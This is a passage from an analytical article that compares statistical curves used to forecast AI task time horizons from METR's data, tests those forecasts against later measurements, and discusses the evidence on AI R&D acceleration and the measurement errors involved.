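| BIC | 2.7 | 17% |
| AICc | 3.8 | 22% |

The S-curve of Ge and colleagues reduced the error by 92 percent, so it would still have ranked first under any of these penalties. The extra constant mattered much less than the unequal fitting. AIC and BIC cannot correct for unequal fitting, because they are valid only for comparing curves fitted to the same quantity in the same way.

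They also cannot establish that a curve describes the process behind the data. In *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), adding an unneeded constant to a power law left the fit unchanged to four decimal places, and AIC rose by exactly 2, the penalty for one extra parameter. A sum of three S-curves scored much better than the power law on both criteria, but the paper warns that AIC alone could not identify the kind of process that had produced the prices.

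Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, used AIC to argue for a hyperbola, but for a different quantity. It accepts that METR's own horizon probably grows exponentially, and proposes a horizon relative to humans, which is the task length at which an AI's falling success rate crosses that of the people METR hired. The logarithm of this length is a fraction whose denominator is the difference between the slopes of the two success curves. As an AI's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity.

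The result for Claude Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It would have been 36 minutes if better-paid people could have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post's author warned against taking the larger number literally and called for better human data. This one assumption about human performance changes the measurement by a factor of about 12 billion, and AIC cannot correct for that.

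### Four shapes with nearly equal scores

In February 2026 the statistical analyst Jonas Moss published a more careful comparison on LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss fitted the same statistical model to the same task results with each curve in turn, changing nothing else. In the model, each task has a difficulty that depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, and each AI system has an ability that follows the curve over time, plus a random amount.

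The four curves fit METR's data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well. The table gives the average forecast for two horizons at 50 percent success, with 95 percent intervals for the longer horizon of 125 years, which is roughly Lifland's threshold for an automated coder.

| Curve for ability | Constants | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
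| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating (S-shaped) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves differ by two and a half years on average. Earlier, titotal had illustrated the same underdetermination with a pair of fits, and this comparison adds task-level data and a common scoring method.

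Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, using a Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis starts from a range of plausible values set before looking at the data (the prior) and uses the data to update it (giving the posterior). The posterior for the singularity date was almost the same as the prior, so the measurements contained practically no information about that date. Valentin2026's fits gave the date to the day, but only with the exponent fixed in advance.

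Moss treated the human task times as exact, one of several omissions that could matter, and warned that this made all the intervals too narrow. In a later note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry estimated that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks whose times METR's researchers had only estimated, the factor was four.

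The main analysis also omitted the oldest models. When a commenter pointed out that METR had data back to 2019, Moss added those models, and the four curves still scored about equally. But the longer series had a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss had wanted to fit two straight lines joined at a break but had not, partly because the calculations took so long.

None of Moss's four curves was a broken line, but Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted one. In this fit, the break came in early 2024, and ability rose more than seven times as fast afterward. A method that weights models based on their predictions gave the broken line 64 percent of the weight and a single line 36 percent, which Korenblit described as a lean and not a clear win. A broken line is consistent with titotal's suggestion that the recent speed-up could be a switch to a faster exponential.

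### What leave-one-out scores test

Moss ranked the curves by leave-one-out cross-validation. The method removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, checks how well it predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. To see why this can expose overfitting, suppose four AI systems come out a year apart, with horizons 0, 1, 2.4 and 3 doublings above the first. The table gives the total squared error in doublings.

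| Curve | All four points used in the fit | Each point left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Parabola | 0.07 | 3.20 |

The parabola fits better in-sample than the straight line but predicts left-out points far worse. The true value for the fourth system is 3 doublings. With that system left out of the fit, the straight line predicts 3.5 and the parabola predicts 4.2.

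Moss's version adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the missing results. The four curves' scores differed by at most about six points across thousands of results. But each missing result was one system's performance on one task, and the model could estimate that system's ability from its results on many other tasks, whatever the trend curve implied for its release date. The near-tie therefore mostly shows that the four versions describe existing systems in about the same way, and is weak evidence that they would forecast equally well.

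Removing a whole system at a time would be a harder test, but it still wouldn't test forecasting if later systems stayed in the data. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, note that leave-one-out scores are too optimistic in that case, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. They recommend fitting only the data up to some date and predicting what comes after it. In the small example, only the prediction for the fourth system is made this way. METR's series is short, so such a test leaves few points to fit and few to check against.

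Other out-of-sample tests on METR's data have a similar limit. Barry held out one group of related tasks at a time and found that predictions improved when all AI systems shared the same slope on the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also tested their models on held-out groups of tasks, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted the models without release dates and do not challenge the exponential trend.

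Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steeply again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons can grow faster while AI systems cross this flat stretch, even if their underlying ability improves at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should follow a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, METR's present limit, so a future bend in the horizon curve could come from the tasks as well as from the AI systems.

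## How the forecasts fared on later measurements

METR's later measurements allow an out-of-sample test of these forecasts. For each system released after a forecaster's data ended, the miss in doublings is

log₂(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

A miss of +1 means that the measured horizon was twice the forecast, and −1 means that it was half.

### Three exponential forecasts

The simplest test runs from METR's figure of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the table,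 a work week counts as a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and the misses are in brackets.

| System | Measured | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.5 hours (+0.6) | 2.4 hours (0.0) | 2.8 hours (−0.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.7 hours (+2.1) | 6.7 hours (+0.8) | 9.5 hours (+0.3) |
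| Best systems, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 6.7 hours (+2.6) | 32 hours (+0.3) | 59 hours (−0.6) |

The forecast from METR's long-run doubling time of seven months was too low by a factor of six. The forecast from the 104-day doubling time was much closer, although that figure came from the 2024 models alone and Kwa and colleagues had found it hard to distinguish from noise. A cautious forecaster in March 2025 would have wrongly trusted the longer series. The four-month forecast benefits somewhat from hindsight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months as the original chart's finding, but the 2025 paper's main figure was seven months.

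The last row is approximate. The best systems came out some time before the update, and each month between their release and the update adds a seventh of a doubling to the seven-month forecast's miss and a quarter of a doubling to the four-month forecast's miss. If the true horizon were 30 or 50 hours instead of 40, the misses would shift by 0.3 to 0.4 doublings. The seven-month forecast is still wrong with either correction.

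Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had more data for her forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure is at her 80th percentile, 0.7 doublings above the median. Another early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November doubling time shows no slowdown yet.

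### The early hyperbolas and the S-curve

The hyperbolas that Valentin2026 preferred, with exponents of 1 to 3, all failed because the last of their singularity dates, 15 November 2026, passed with horizons still finite. Hyperbolas with larger exponents had later singularities and still gave finite forecasts for 20 November 2026. An exponent of 4 gave about 325 hours, three doublings too high, and an exponent of 5 gave about 127 hours, 1.7 doublings too high. The errors shrink as the hyperbola approaches an exponential. An exponential that starts from GPT-5's horizon and doubles every 4.5 months, the rate from gjm's equal-terms fit, gives about 25 hours, 0.7 doublings too low.

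The S-curve of Ge and colleagues was instead too low. It was fitted to data up to November 2025 and had a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. Almost the first systems outside that data exceeded the ceiling. METR measured GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 6 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from two months later, at 12 hours. By November 2026 the curve was more than three doublings too low.

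### The AI 2027 curve

AI 2027's superexponential curve is harder to judge because it stayed close to an exponential for most of the period. It describes the 80 percent horizon, starting at 15 minutes in April 2025. The table compares the curve, before any research speedup, with an exponential that doubles every 4.5 months.

| Date and system | Measured 80% horizon | Superexponential | Exponential |
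|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| December 2025, GPT-5.2 | 55 minutes | 54 minutes | 51 minutes |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes | 70 minutes |
| December 2026 | | 12 hours | 5.4 hours |

Both curves passed this test for ten months, missing by at most about 0.2 doublings. In February 2026 they were 0.16 doublings apart. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR suggested that 80 percent horizons should perhaps be about 20 percent longer, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase. A 20 percent increase is 0.26 doublings, which is more than the gap between the curves.

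AI 2027's publicised graph, which did not come from the forecasting model, was about two doublings too high by December 2025, but the model's own curve was almost exactly right. Some readers had already declared the superexponential forecast refuted. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, the commenter β-redex compared GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon with the graph, which reached four hours at the end of 2025.

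By December 2026 the curves differ by 1.1 doublings, enough for a good measurement to distinguish them. Dividing the 50 percent horizon of 40 hours by its ratio to the 80 percent horizon gives a rough 80 percent horizon. That ratio was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 for GPT-5, 7 for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the estimate ranges from 4 to 10 hours. The more recent ratios favour the exponential, but the top of the range almost reaches the superexponential curve. The research speedup in the full model would raise both curves and make the higher estimates fit better.

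### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

Growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than METR's long-run trend, but this could be because the doubling time fell once and then stayed at its new level.

The published doubling times look more like a single change than a continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year in early 2026, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches the figure reported in November. Under AI 2027's 10 percent rule, the doubling time should have fallen from 4.5 months in April 2025 to about 2.5 months by late 2026. But a fitted doubling time averages over all the systems in the fit, so it would lag behind a real acceleration.

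Shorter periods are too noisy to show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 3.1 months. From Opus 4.6 to the work-week horizon of November 2026, it doubled about every 5.2 months, which looks like a slowdown. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the later doublings also took 3.1 months each, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth at all. Estimates for the same year also differ. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found 104 days for 2024.

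The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. If reinforcement learning caused the change, a single shift to a faster exponential would be a natural result, though the speed-up may be limited to this kind of work.

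### The acceleration estimate at Anthropic

A more direct argument for continuing acceleration is that AI systems now speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

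The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is not a time horizon. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through eight of its leading models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it, within the error. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could therefore show one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

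The estimate also does not fit well with METR's public time horizons. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the index, a 1.9-fold acceleration should have cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.9 months. The public horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later, which is three doublings at an average of four months each. The public series omits unreleased models, which may explain the difference. The conversion may also explain it, because a point on the index may not correspond to the same number of doublings at every level.

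In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra extrapolates from METR's estimate, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. She argues that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra arrives at about ten times because new ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

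Cotra writes that if this speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected a much later date. Mowshowitz also considers a doubled pace in late 2026 several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If half of progress normally comes from algorithms, as the original AI 2027 model assumed, an overall pace of s times normal requires algorithmic progress at 2s − 1 times its normal pace. For METR's interval of 1.3 to 3, algorithmic progress must be 1.6 to 5 times normal, so the required labour speedup is 2.6 to 25 times, even before ideas become harder to find.

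Compounding is a further assumption, because METR's central figure compares the pace in two periods and cannot show whether the pace was still rising within the second. Cotra's own reasoning implies that AI assistance must keep growing just to hold the new pace, since ideas become harder to find while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Growth accelerates only if the assistance grows faster than the difficulty. This may well be happening, but showing it would require several successive measurements of the pace, or the material that Anthropic redacted.

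### Horizons on real company work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that both AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google released on work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Those in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam also gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best systems on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

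The METR-style figures were converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than measured directly, but other evidence supports a large gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR's November update also included less well-defined work, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them useful.

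Part of the gap arises because the two horizons measure different things. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. An experienced employee would finish the same task sooner, so an AI system would have a shorter horizon if measured against that employee's times.

The choice of an 80 percent success threshold also matters. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of around two hours. That is about a twentieth of METR's work week, a smaller gap than any of Naam's. Naam considers the objection that some company tasks may have been impossible. If one task in ten is impossible, an AI system must complete 89 percent of the others to reach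 80 percent overall. On a success curve with β = 1, this halves the 80 percent horizon but shortens the 50 percent horizon by a fifth.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the forecasts by about 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling, without changing their shape. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. If that continued, the trend on real work would have a different slope from METR's. But four months is a very short period, and OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 percent in March. Naam's data are a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but they are much weaker evidence for a new growth curve.

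### Errors in the measurements

METR changed its task suite while the forecasts were being tested. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report. Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 57 minutes on the new one, a difference of almost half a doubling. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

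Even the larger suite had few long tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the older suite's tasks also relied on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human measurement.

The intervals are correspondingly wide. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends are 3.5 doublings apart, which is a year of growth at the recent pace or two years at METR's long-run pace. A forecast can therefore miss the central estimate for one system by a doubling or more and still fall within the interval.

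The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error common to all the human times leaves the slope unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. In its March note, METR estimated that capping task length at eight hours would have a smaller effect, cutting 50-percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

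ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the slope. If so, the people who did the easier tasks would have needed more time for the long tasks than METR recorded. The measured horizons would then be too short at the top of the scale, and true growth would be faster than METR's trend.

### An uneven scale

The scale may also have made growth appear to accelerate, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Suppose an AI system's ability rises steadily and its horizon normally doubles every six months. If a doubling on the flat stretch takes only a third as much extra ability, the horizon will double every two months there and every six months afterwards. Someone whose data ended on the flat stretch would wrongly infer that ability was accelerating.

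The dates fit this explanation for 2024. METR estimates a time horizon of four minutes for both GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eleven months later, had a horizon of about an hour. Leading systems therefore crossed most of the flat stretch during the period when growth seemed to speed up. This is an inference from the shape of the scale.

The flat stretch may account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but it cannot explain the fast growth since then, because the doubling time should have lengthened once systems had passed 30 minutes. Instead, horizons grew from about one hour to about 40 hours in 21 months, doubling slightly faster than every four months. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis covers the 228-task suite, so it does not show whether the longer tasks added in November contain another flat stretch.
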